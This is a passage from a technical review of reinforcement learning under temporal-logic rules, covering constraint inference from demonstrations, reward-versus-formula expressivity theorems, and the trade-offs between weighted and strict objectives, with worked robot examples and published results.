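Suppose an agent earns more reward the closer it is to a goal, and the demonstrators avoid blue regions until they have reached a green one. The first policy is trained without a formula, so it heads straight for the goal. If the constraint player responds with "eventually green", the next policy may cut through blue on its way to green. Its runs satisfy the current formula but differ from the demonstrations, and this difference moves the constraint player towards "no blue until green". These runs serve the same purpose as the counterexamples of Chou, Ozay and Berenson, but they come from reinforcement learning, so the method does not need a model of the environment.

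Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) introduced the game in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* for constraints on single states and actions. They prove that at least one of the constraints found during the game leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and, given enough rounds, is almost as safe. The proof assumes a convex set of candidate constraints and a constraint player whose average regret tends to zero. The guarantee does not directly apply to ILCL, because formulas are discrete and ILCL's search can miss the best one.

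### Searching for a formula

ILCL uses a version of temporal logic for finite runs, with basic statements such as "the distance to the nearest red region is more than 0.2". The constraint player scores a formula by its fitness:

$$F_k(\varphi)=\frac{\text{number of policy runs that violate }\varphi}{\text{number of policy runs}}\;\times\prod_{\xi\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}}\mathbf 1[\xi\models\varphi]$$

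If a formula rejects 240 of 300 policy runs and accepts every demonstration, its fitness is 0.8. If any demonstration violates it, its fitness is 0, so a single careless demonstration can rule out the correct formula.

A genetic algorithm searches for formulas with high fitness:

1. Build a starting population. With κ state variables there are 2κ inequalities, each putting an upper or lower limit on one variable. Combining them with "next", "eventually", "always", "until" and "release" gives 6κ + 8κ² short formulas. ("a release b" means that b must hold up to and including the moment when a first holds, or throughout if a never does.) The navigation tasks have 10 variables and therefore 860 such formulas, of which the algorithm uses a subset. It also adds some longer random formulas.
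2. For each formula, search for the thresholds that give the highest fitness.
3. Select the fittest formulas as parents, after subtracting a penalty for length.
4. Create new formulas by swapping parts between two parents, replacing or deleting a part, or inserting an operator. Then return to step 2.

The designer need not supply a template, unlike in Ankit Shah and colleagues' Bayesian method, which considers only three kinds of clause.

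The fitness score favours strict formulas. Even when a policy obeys the true rule, its runs still count as bad examples, so a formula that excludes them because of some accidental difference from the demonstrations scores higher than the true one. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in their own game, where a policy that acts partly at random can reach many states and the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. The policy player in ILCL uses soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that also encourages randomness. The length penalty limits this bias. At the end, ILCL also compares all the formulas it has found and keeps the one whose policy chooses actions closest to the demonstrators'.

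### Spreading the cost of a violation

The policy player works on the product MDP, but it learns whether a run satisfied the formula only when the run ends. Cho and colleagues first make the signal more informative by letting the cost of a run ξ depend on its robustness ρ:

$$C'(\xi)=\alpha\,\mathbf 1[\xi\not\models\varphi]+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\min\{\max\{-\rho(\xi,\varphi),\,0\},\,\Upsilon\}}{\Upsilon}$$

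Here α is between 0 and 1, and Υ limits the effect of very large violations. With α = 0.5 and Υ = 1, a run with robustness −0.2 gets a penalty of 0.6, and a run that satisfies the formula gets none.

The algorithm then assigns each step the average cost of the recorded runs that contain it, where a step is a combination of environment state, automaton state and action. If a step occurs in one run with a cost of 0.6 and in two that satisfied the formula and so had zero cost, its cost is 0.2. Steps that occur mostly in bad runs get high costs, even if the algorithm can't identify which of them caused the violation. A harmless step that occurs in a bad run also gets a cost, which falls as more good runs contain it.

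With these step costs cₜ, the policy player uses a Lagrangian method:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(r_t-\lambda(c_t-d)\big)\Big],\qquad d=\frac{\varepsilon\alpha}{N},\quad\varepsilon<1$$

A violating run has a cost of at least α, so one violation among the N runs sampled from the current policy raises the average cost to at least α/N, which is above the budget d. The budget therefore amounts to requiring no violations in the sample. Even with no violations in 100 runs, the violation probability could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

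The postponement problem also reappears, because an agent could stay wherever the reward is high and satisfy the formula only at the last step. Cho and colleagues prevent this by giving high rewards only in accepting states. But to do this, a designer must already know something about the formula that the algorithm is supposed to discover.

### Four simulated tasks

| Task | Demonstrations | True rule | Change in the transfer test |
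|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | workspace 1.5 times as large, new regions |
| Navigation 2 | 20 | visit red, then green, then blue | the same |
| Wiping | 100 | press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | wavy surfaces |
| Peg in a shallow hole | 100 | keep the tilted peg in contact with the hole, and with the gripper's jaw until it is fully in | holes tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10° |

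The researchers compared ILCL with five other methods. Three learn constraints on single states and actions, including the original game of Kim and colleagues. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, imitate the demonstrator with policies that divide a task into stages.

ILCL had the lowest violation rate in all four training environments. On the first navigation rule, its highest rate was 32.5%, 50.4% lower than Hier-AIRL's, the best of the other methods. In the transfer tests, the other methods violated the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL again did best, but it violated the rule in 63.3% of transfer runs on the peg task. Cho and colleagues point out that this measure counts a slip at a single step as a full violation and that the Lagrangian method softens the constraint in favour of reward, but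 63.3% is still high for a method meant to enforce a rule.

None of the other methods infers a temporal-logic formula, so the comparison is good evidence that temporal rules need a temporal representation. It does not test whether learning the formula and policy together works better than inferring the formula first.

### How close the recovered formulas come

For each task, Cho and colleagues also compared one recovered formula with the true one. They trained policies under the recovered formula, kept 1,000 runs that satisfied it, and counted how many violated the true one. Rewards are scaled so that the demonstrators' reward is 1.

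| Task | Violations of the true rule | Reward | How the recovered formula differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 1.3% | 0.83 | "always avoid red" moves inside the "until"; distances change slightly |
| Navigation 2 | 18.5% | 0.69 | different nesting of the three visits |
| Wiping | 0% | 0.97 | different nesting; minimum contact force of 1.661 instead of 1.6 |
| Peg in a shallow hole | 11.2% | 0.95 | extra upper limit on the tilt; slightly looser contact with the jaw |

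Because every run in this comparison already satisfied the recovered formula, the violation rates show only whether that formula is too permissive. A formula that was far too strict, allowing only one safe run, would still have a violation rate of 0%. Low values in the reward column may indicate that the formula is too strict, but a poorly trained policy would also lower the reward.

Keeping only these runs also hides how often the policies violated the recovered formulas. If the peg formula in the table were typical of those in the transfer test, at least 59% of runs would have to violate the recovered formula itself to produce the overall violation rate of 63.3%. Most of the failures would then come from training the policy rather than from the formula. But the 63.3% is an average over five recovered formulas, and some of the others may be worse than the peg formula.

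The second navigation rule shows how a formula can fit the data and still have the wrong meaning. Leaving out the distances, the true and recovered formulas are

$$\text{true: } F\big(\text{red}\;\&\;F(\text{green}\;\&\;F\,\text{blue})\big)\qquad\text{recovered: } \big((F\,\text{blue})\;U\;\text{green}\big)\;U\;\text{red}$$

The recovered formula means that, at every step before the agent reaches red, a visit to green must be under way or still to come, and until that visit the agent must have blue at its current step or later. Every run that visits red, green and blue in order satisfies this. So do some runs that break the true rule:

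| Run | True formula | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| red, later green, later blue | satisfied | satisfied |
| blue, later green, later red | violated | violated |
| starts in red, then goes straight to the goal | violated | satisfied |
| green one step before red, later blue | violated | satisfied |
| red, later blue, then green one step after blue | violated | satisfied |

The recovered formula puts conditions only on the steps before red, so it requires nothing of an agent that starts in red. The first navigation formula has a similar gap. It matches the true rule unless the agent starts in green, when it no longer requires the agent to avoid red. Demonstrations that never start in these regions cannot reveal either gap. A person could find both by reading the formulas, but nested "until" operators are easy to misread.

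In the physical trials, a Franka Emika Panda robot arm had to insert a peg into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°. The researchers reused the formula learned in simulation but trained a new policy for each hole, which took four hours and up to 10,000 steps on the real robot. The arm inserted the peg into all three holes while keeping it in stable contact. These trials show that the formula can be used outside the simulator, but the researchers describe them as qualitative and give no violation rate.

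### Learning only the thresholds

Yifru and Baheri make the search much easier by fixing the structure of an STL formula in advance. For example, the designer may know that a robot must stay between two boundaries without knowing where they are. The template is then G ¬(x < a or x > b), and the algorithm has to find a and b. It begins with ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones, and repeats four steps:

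1. Choose the thresholds that best separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones.
2. Train a policy to maximise the known reward under the resulting formula, with a Lagrangian method that charges 1 for every step in violation.
3. Record 50 runs of this policy and have a person label each one safe or unsafe.
4. Stop if the share of safe runs exceeds a target. Otherwise, add the new labels to the data and return to step 1.

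For step 1, the algorithm minimises the average of two error rates:

$$f=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{safe runs the formula rejects}}{\text{all safe runs}}+\frac{\text{unsafe runs the formula accepts}}{\text{all unsafe runs}}\right)$$

It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how f depends on the thresholds and then tries the values with the greatest expected improvement.

The experiments used three environments from Safety-Gymnasium. In Circle, a robot earns reward for circling quickly between two boundaries. In Goal, it must reach a series of targets without entering any of eight circular hazards. In Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner must obey a speed limit.

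| Task | Unknown thresholds | Average rounds | Labels in total | True values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 boundaries | 9 | 470 | −1.20 and 1.00 | −0.93 and 1.06 |
| Goal | 16 hazard coordinates | 17 | 870 | eight hazard centres | centres wrong by 0.03 to 0.60 |
| Half Cheetah | 1 speed limit | 6 | 320 | 3.21 | 3.35 |

A program labelled each run by applying the true formula, so the labels contained no mistakes. The experiments therefore don't show how well the method works when a tired or inconsistent person does the labelling.

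Yifru and Baheri compared their policies with policies trained without constraints and policies trained under the true formula. These are the average rewards per episode at the end of training, with the number of violating steps in brackets:

| Task | No constraint | True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3 (390.3) | 54.9 (1.4) | 57.0 (8.4) |
| Goal | 28.2 (48.8) | 11.5 (4.9) | 16.5 (24.3) |
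| Half Cheetah | 10,371 (957.6) | 2,676 (1.7) | 2,115 (0.6) |

They conclude that learning the thresholds works about as well as knowing them. That is fair for Circle and Half Cheetah, but in Goal the learned formula led to five times as many violations as the true one. The main reason may be that the algorithm misplaced hazards. It put one centre 0.60 from its true position, and each hazard has a radius of only 0.4, so the learned circle covers about 14% of the real hazard. The formula still misclassified only 5.3% of labelled runs, but a low error rate on recorded runs is weak evidence about places that few of them pass through.

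The two boundaries in Circle show a bias in the opposite direction. The learned right boundary is slightly too permissive. If a policy uses the extra room, it crosses the real boundary, the labeller marks its runs unsafe, and the next round can correct the error. The left boundary is too strict by 0.27, which is harder to correct. A policy that stays within the learned boundary never enters the strip between −1.20 and −0.93, so it produces no runs that could show the strip to be safe. The stopping rule doesn't help, because it depends only on the share of safe runs.

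The stopping targets were also modest, at 90% for Circle and Half Cheetah and 75% for Goal. On Goal, the method can therefore finish with a policy that breaks the rule in almost a quarter of its runs. Producing the labels requires unsafe runs in every round before the last, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.

### What the known reward contributes

Yifru and Baheri's method learns the rule from a person's labels. The reward only affects what the policy does, and therefore which runs the person sees. In ILCL, nobody labels the policy's runs, so the reward itself serves as evidence about the rule.

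In the wiping task, the robot earns 2 per step whenever its contact force f exceeds 0.05, and loses 0.2f². The reward alone therefore favours the lightest touch that still counts as contact, which earns almost 2 per step. The demonstrators press with a force of at least 1.6, which earns at most 1.49. Nothing in the reward explains why they give up about half a unit per step, which suggests that they are following a rule. If the reward had included a bonus for pressing hard, the same demonstrations would have needed no rule to explain them.

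Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, state this reasoning as a lemma. If an expert follows the best permitted run for a known reward, any different actions from the same state that would earn more in total must break the constraint at some point. Their method uses a learned model of the environment to predict what would happen if the expert's actions changed slightly. The changes predicted to earn more reward become artificial bad examples, so nobody has to carry out an unsafe run.

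In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions as a share of the area covered by either. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the main existing method, which also received runs that might have broken the constraint. These constraints apply to single states instead of whole runs. The method also needs a known reward, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation.

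Even with a known reward, demonstrations of a single task can leave the rule unclear. Kim and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten possible goals. From demonstrations for one goal, their method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Demonstrations for all ten goals recovered the real walls approximately. Their sufficient condition for identifying a constraint exactly is far more demanding, requiring as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 500 for a grid of 100 cells with five actions.

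### Why demonstrations alone cannot determine both

When the reward is unknown too, at least two explanations can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a waiter carries plates from a kitchen to a hall. The direct path is 10 metres long and crosses a rug, the path around the rug is 12 metres long, and the waiter always goes around. There may be a rule against walking on the rug, or the waiter may dislike crossing it as much as walking an extra 5 metres.

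| Explanation | Reward | Formula | Way round is 2 metres longer | Way round is 8 metres longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | −1 per metre | G ¬rug | goes round | goes round |
| Preference | −1 per metre, −5 for crossing the rug | none | goes round | crosses the rug |

If we know that the reward is only −1 per metre, the detour is evidence of a rule. If we know that the reward also includes the −5, we can explain the detour without a rule. If we don't know which reward applies, we can't decide between these explanations by observing more trips between the same two rooms, as with the left turns in the post-delivery example.

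Demonstrations in other buildings help, some more than others. If the waiter never makes mistakes, one walk across the rug is enough to disprove the rule, but detours can't prove it, however many there are, because the waiter might only dislike the rug. If the longest recorded detour added 30 metres, a waiter willing to walk up to 31 extra metres to avoid the rug would fit the data as well as one forbidden to cross it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this kind of ambiguity as the reason methods in the field generally assume an observable reward.

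The ambiguity is mathematical as well as practical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that maximise a reward r while keeping the expected cost ψ of violations within a budget. Under standard conditions, including a term that makes the best policy unique, they prove that such an agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with the reward

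$$r-\xi^*\psi$$

where ξ* ≥ 0 is a fixed price per unit of cost. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot show whether an agent is obeying a constraint or paying a price. The right price changes with the environment, however. In the waiter's case, any price above 2 reproduces the ban in the first building, but the second building requires a price above 8. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to carry over to new transition probabilities and constraints only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

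One response is to allow only behaviour that the demonstrations show to be safe, without trying to identify the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume that several experts pursue different unknown rewards under the same limits on expected cost. Any random mixture of safe policies then also stays within the limits, so an agent can safely maximise a new reward over mixtures of the experts' policies. They prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The method can be too cautious, since a robot that has only seen the waiter go round the rug will always go round it, even if crossing it would be safe.

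Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer both parts. (Syed Shah, the first author, is neither of the Shahs mentioned earlier.) In a small grid world, one simulated expert prefers grass, another prefers rocks, and neither may enter water. From 20 unlabelled runs, the algorithm sorted the experts into two groups, estimated the preferences of each, and correctly identified the water as forbidden. It also wrongly marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that neither expert happened to visit. The algorithm marks an unvisited tile as forbidden if doing so makes the demonstrations more probable by at least a threshold that the designer chooses. If the threshold is too low, the algorithm treats tiles that the experts merely disliked as forbidden, and if it is too high, the algorithm misses real constraints.

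## Arguments for and against one integrated objective

A large enough penalty for breaking a rule can make an agent behave exactly as if it had to obey the rule. A designer might therefore drop the temporal-logic formula and encode the whole objective in the reward. According to the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, this should always be possible, because every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

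### Can a reward replace the formula?

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of runs. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

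Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and presses either a red or a blue button in each. The designer accepts two policies: red in the first room and blue in the second, or the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, both colours must be optimal in both rooms, so pressing red everywhere is optimal too. The designer can avoid this by adding the last colour pressed to the state and rewarding a change of colour. In a product MDP, an automaton provides this kind of memory.

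Tasks with no suitable reward are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, for each of many settings of a small environment, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. For a known finite environment, their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

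In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) ask whether a designer who does not know the transition probabilities can replace a temporal-logic formula with a reward. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward must also have the highest probability of satisfying the formula. They prove that no discounted reward achieves this for "eventually" or "always" formulas in general, even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

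For example, suppose the agent receives a single reward of 1 when it reaches its goal, with γ = 0.99. A fast route reaches the goal after one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently, so it is worth 0.89. A slow route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the goal at each step. It always gets there eventually but is worth only 0.09, so the agent takes the fast route. Raising γ to 0.99999 makes the slow route worth 0.99, and the agent correctly chooses it. But if the slow route were slow enough, the agent would still choose the fast one.

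Long-run average rewards avoid this problem. If the agent earns 1 at every step after reaching its goal, its average reward equals its probability of getting there. For an "always" formula, it earns 1 at every step until a violation.

Formulas such as GF office are harder to express as rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels works for this formula in every environment. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 at each step if the robot has visited the office in the last 100 steps. One action gives the robot a 0.9 chance of staying in the office forever and otherwise leads to a dead end, for an average reward of 0.9. Another action guarantees one visit in every 10,000 steps, for an average reward of 0.01. The first action therefore earns more reward, although only the second satisfies the formula with probability 1. A machine with a longer memory would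 fail in an environment with longer gaps between visits.

They left open whether a machine that also reads the environment's states and actions could succeed. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that it can, for every LTL formula. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine selects small accepting end components in which each state has only one permitted action. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent stays inside one of these, and permanently stops giving reward if the agent takes any other action there. In the three-place building, the robot could receive 1 per step for going back and forth between the office and the coffee room, but nothing in the long run for idling in the office. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine records those it has seen and revises its components whenever it sees a new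 transition.

This memory can be enormous. The three-place building has nine product states and three actions, which allow 243 conceivable transitions and more than 10⁷³ different records of them. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only one state more than the automaton. The paper also gives an algorithm that eventually finds an optimal policy by solving discounted problems with γ closer and closer to 1. There is no way to tell in advance when this will happen, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem for learning LTL from samples.

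These theorems do not contradict each other, because they allow the reward different kinds of information:

| Source | Task | Reward allowed | Does a suitable reward always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues | acceptable policies or rankings | discounted, no memory | no, even in a known environment |
| Alur and colleagues | "eventually" or "always" | discounted, any memory | no |
| Alur and colleagues | "eventually" or "always" | average, finite memory of labels | yes |
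| Alur and colleagues | "infinitely often" | average, finite memory of labels | no |
| *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* | "exactly once" | average, no memory | no, even in a known environment |
| *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* | any LTL formula | average, finite memory of states and actions | yes |

None of these results covers a formula together with a second reward, and the successful translation is poorly suited to combining the two. Every policy that maximises the translated reward satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability, but some policies that satisfy it equally well do not maximise the reward. For example, a robot earns no reward for visiting both rooms by a more fuel-efficient loop than the one the machine selected. A designer who ranked this reward first and fuel second would therefore rule out many of the policies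 that the formula allows. Kazemi and colleagues combined a formula and an average reward in one machine, but only for absolute-liveness formulas and only to within ε of the best reward.

### Arguments for one objective

The arguments for the average-reward translation are practical. It turns a formula into a standard problem, so designers can use existing algorithms and benefit from any future improvements to them. A single optimiser can also find behaviour that serves both the formula and the reward, as when the FlatWorld agent made detours to purple regions between its required visits.

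A single optimiser can handle two aims that are written separately. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) states each rule as a separate constraint on how often a behaviour should occur, and trains one policy with a Lagrangian method. A designer is more likely to lose behaviour that serves both aims well by attaching a filter to a policy that was trained without it.

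A single objective also makes the trade-off between reward and satisfaction probability explicit. A designer who sets λ = 60 values each percentage point of satisfaction probability at 0.6 units of reward, and other people can dispute that figure. A threshold also implies a trade-off, but its rate depends on the environment. In the two-route example, meeting a threshold of 0.95 means giving up 0.6 units of reward per percentage point gained. If the long route earned −90 instead of 4, the agent would still meet the threshold, but would give up 10 units per percentage point.

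Roy and colleagues reply that an exchange rate may exist in theory and still be very hard to find. They trained agents to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward:

| Rules | Training runs | Runs that obeyed the rules and performed well |
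|---|---|---|
| marker | 7 | many |
| marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Weights that were too low led agents to ignore the rules, and weights that were too high distracted them from the goal. The search tried only seven values per weight, so good weights for all three rules may still exist. Roy and colleagues conclude that the reward hypothesis should not determine how engineers design rewards, because the right reward may be too complex for a person to devise. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) also notes that no systematic procedure exists for tuning such weights.

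A third advantage is that one objective can weigh minor violations against serious ones. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* does this by scoring runs on a scale. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that breaks an "always" rule at step 10 scores about 0.10, while one that breaks it at step 500 scores 0.993. Such scores also allow compromises between conflicting rules. No run can satisfy both "always keep the door open" and "eventually close it", so under ordinary LTL every run fails equally. Under the discounted version, the best run closes the door after 69 steps and scores about 0.5. If all operators share one discount factor, a reward machine expresses the formula exactly, and an agent can learn a policy for it from a bounded number of samples.

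The same grading is a weakness when a rule must never fail. A robot that works for 500 steps and then falls down the stairs receives more than 99% of the full score. Such a score blurs the distinction between required and desired behaviour, which Voloshin and colleagues want to preserve.

### Arguments for a separate formula

The researcher Csaba Szepesvári argues in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that the problems people want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives.

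The most fundamental objection comes from decision theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary between steps, can represent a set of preferences over histories exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness.** The designer can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
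- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference.** Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

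The button task violates the last axiom, but extra memory can repair that violation. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can violate independence and continuity, as the two-route example illustrates. Under a threshold of 0.95, the designer prefers the long route because the short one satisfies the formula with probability only 0.9. Now suppose a coin toss sends the robot down the long route on heads and lets the designer choose on tails. Choosing the short route on tails gives an overall satisfaction probability of 0.95 and a reward of 7, compared with 4 for always taking the long route. The designer now prefers the short route, although the coin toss mixed both options with the same alternative, the long route.

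The ranked formulation violates continuity. Suppose two long routes have rewards of 5 and 4, and both rank above the short route. A gamble between the better long route and the short route is worse than the other long route if it has any chance of the short route, and better if it has none, so no gamble is exactly as good. The weighted formulation satisfies both axioms because it averages a score computed separately for each run.

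Bowling and colleagues identify what a designer must accept for the reward hypothesis to hold, but they don't conclude that designers should abandon constraints. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that these conditions exclude goals that the designer cannot compare or cannot measure on a common scale. The reversal after the coin toss looks reasonable if the threshold is a risk budget across many trips, since safe trips leave more of the budget for the others. It looks less reasonable if the threshold protects one particular person, who gains nothing from the robot's caution elsewhere.

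Linear temporal logic (LTL) also cannot express every task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do. For example, a task might require that the agent can always return to its starting state. LTL cannot express this requirement either, because it describes single runs and not the options open to the agent at each point.

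People can also inspect and reuse a separate formula. Alur and colleagues point out that anyone can check a finished policy against the formula, however the agent learned it. The algorithm also receives the formula in advance and can exploit its structure, as CyclER does by giving credit for progress towards satisfying it. Abel and colleagues proved that a reward that expresses a task in one environment may fail to express it in another. A formula over labels can be reused because it keeps its meaning across environments.

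This advantage depends on the labels. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) warn in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* that designers often write labelling functions that are too coarse to guide learning. A building manager who reads G ¬hazard can understand the rule without knowing whether the robot's map marks the hazard in the right place. Reusing the formula in a new building requires a new map, which can contain new mistakes.

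Separation also prevents a change in the reward from unintentionally weakening the rule. In the two-route example, λ = 80 gives the long route a score of 84 and the short route 82. If someone later adds a bonus of 3 for fast deliveries, the short route scores 85 and the robot switches to it, although nobody changed the formula or its weight. Under the ranked or threshold formulation, no bonus could lower the required satisfaction probability. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) recommends constraints for safety partly because the right balance between reward and penalty is hard to find.

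That protection applies to exact solutions. Roy and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning cannot guarantee an optimal policy, so a designer is looking for a reward that leads a particular algorithm to acceptable behaviour. Nor can it guarantee that constraints will be met, since the agents that Cho, Jang and Park trained with a Lagrangian method still broke rules.

### When the formula is wrong

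Suppose a robot's direct route passes an open stairwell, and a formula forbids the robot from entering the danger zone around the stairs. The robot needs 80 centimetres of clear floor and has 90 beside the zone. The direct route gives a reward of 10 and a detour gives 2. If the map shows the zone 5 centimetres too wide, the robot can still take the direct route. If the map shows it 15 centimetres too wide, only 75 centimetres appear clear, so every direct trip counts as a violation. A robot that must always satisfy the formula then takes the detour and loses 80% of its reward.

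In a second building, the map looks the same but is correct. Only 75 centimetres are clear, and squeezing past the stairs causes damage worth 50 on average. The robot's own reward does not include this damage. Here is the average outcome per trip, with the damage deducted:

| Formulation | Map wrong, direct route harmless | Map right, direct route causes damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always obey the formula | 2 | 2 |
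| Satisfaction probability of at least 0.95 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Weighted, λ = 5 | 10 | −40 |
| Weighted, λ = 20 | 2 | 2 |

With λ = 5, the robot ignores the wrong rule and saves 8 per trip, but for the same reason it ignores the correct rule and loses 42. With any λ above 8, it obeys both. With the threshold, the robot can take the direct route on only 5% of trips, so it recovers a twentieth of the loss from a wrong rule.

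The best choice depends on the probability q that the map is right. A robot that always takes the direct route averages 10 − 50q, which is more than 2 only if q is below 0.16. The designer should therefore enforce the rule unless they are more than 84% sure that the map is wrong. Setting λ to the expected damage, 50q, makes the robot choose the better route for every q. This is the best case for a weighted objective, but it requires estimates of both the damage and q. A designer with reliable estimates of both would have less need for a strict rule.

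Because a strict ranking accepts any loss of reward to satisfy a rule, there is no upper limit on the loss from a rule that is too restrictive. But if the map shows the danger zone as narrower than it is, the direct route satisfies the formula, so neither a strict ranking nor a large λ will stop the robot from taking it.

### Refining a formula during training

Ambadkar and colleagues developed AutoSpec, a program that revises a formula when an agent has trouble learning to satisfy it. It works with formulas that combine tasks of the form "reach this region while staying inside that one". These tasks form a graph in which the regions are points and the tasks are the links between them. AutoSpec examines each link where the learned policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, and tries four changes in turn:

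1. Shrink the target region to the part that the agent has managed to reach, and forbid areas where its runs have failed.
2. Add a waypoint based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. Shrink the region where the link begins to the part from which the agent tends to succeed.
4. Add a route through another region that already leads to the target.

AutoSpec keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold. The researchers tested the changes separately in simulated buildings:

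| Difficulty | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| target region includes a blocked room | shrink the target | 15% | 85% |
| shortest path uses a dangerous narrow passage | forbid the passage | 30% | 75% |
| route is long | add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| goal is out of reach from some starting points | shrink the starting region | 40% | 80% |

The interpretation of the last result depends on where the starting region falls in the task. If the robot reaches the region partway through, an earlier policy can learn to bring it to the better part. But if the robot begins the task there, excluding the hopeless starting points raises the measured success rate without helping a robot that starts at one of them.

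AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60% in randomly generated 100-room buildings when used with DiRL, a learner that practises links systematically. Average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. Another learner, LSTS, spread its practice over all the links at once and never completed some of them, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to base a change on.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined formula also satisfies the original. AutoSpec therefore cannot weaken a rule to make it easier to learn, but it also cannot correct a rule that is too strict. In the stairwell example, it could enlarge the danger zone but never restore the 15 centimetres that the map wrongly excluded. It would find a missing rule only if breaking that rule also made the robot fail its task. The experiments had no separate reward, but a tighter formula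 generally leaves fewer policies to choose from when maximising one.

Loosening a rule requires evidence from outside its limits, and an agent that obeys the rule never collects that evidence. The overly strict boundary in Yifru and Baheri's Circle task is an example. Someone with authority over the rule has to supply the evidence, for example by measuring the corridor or approving a supervised trip past the stairs.
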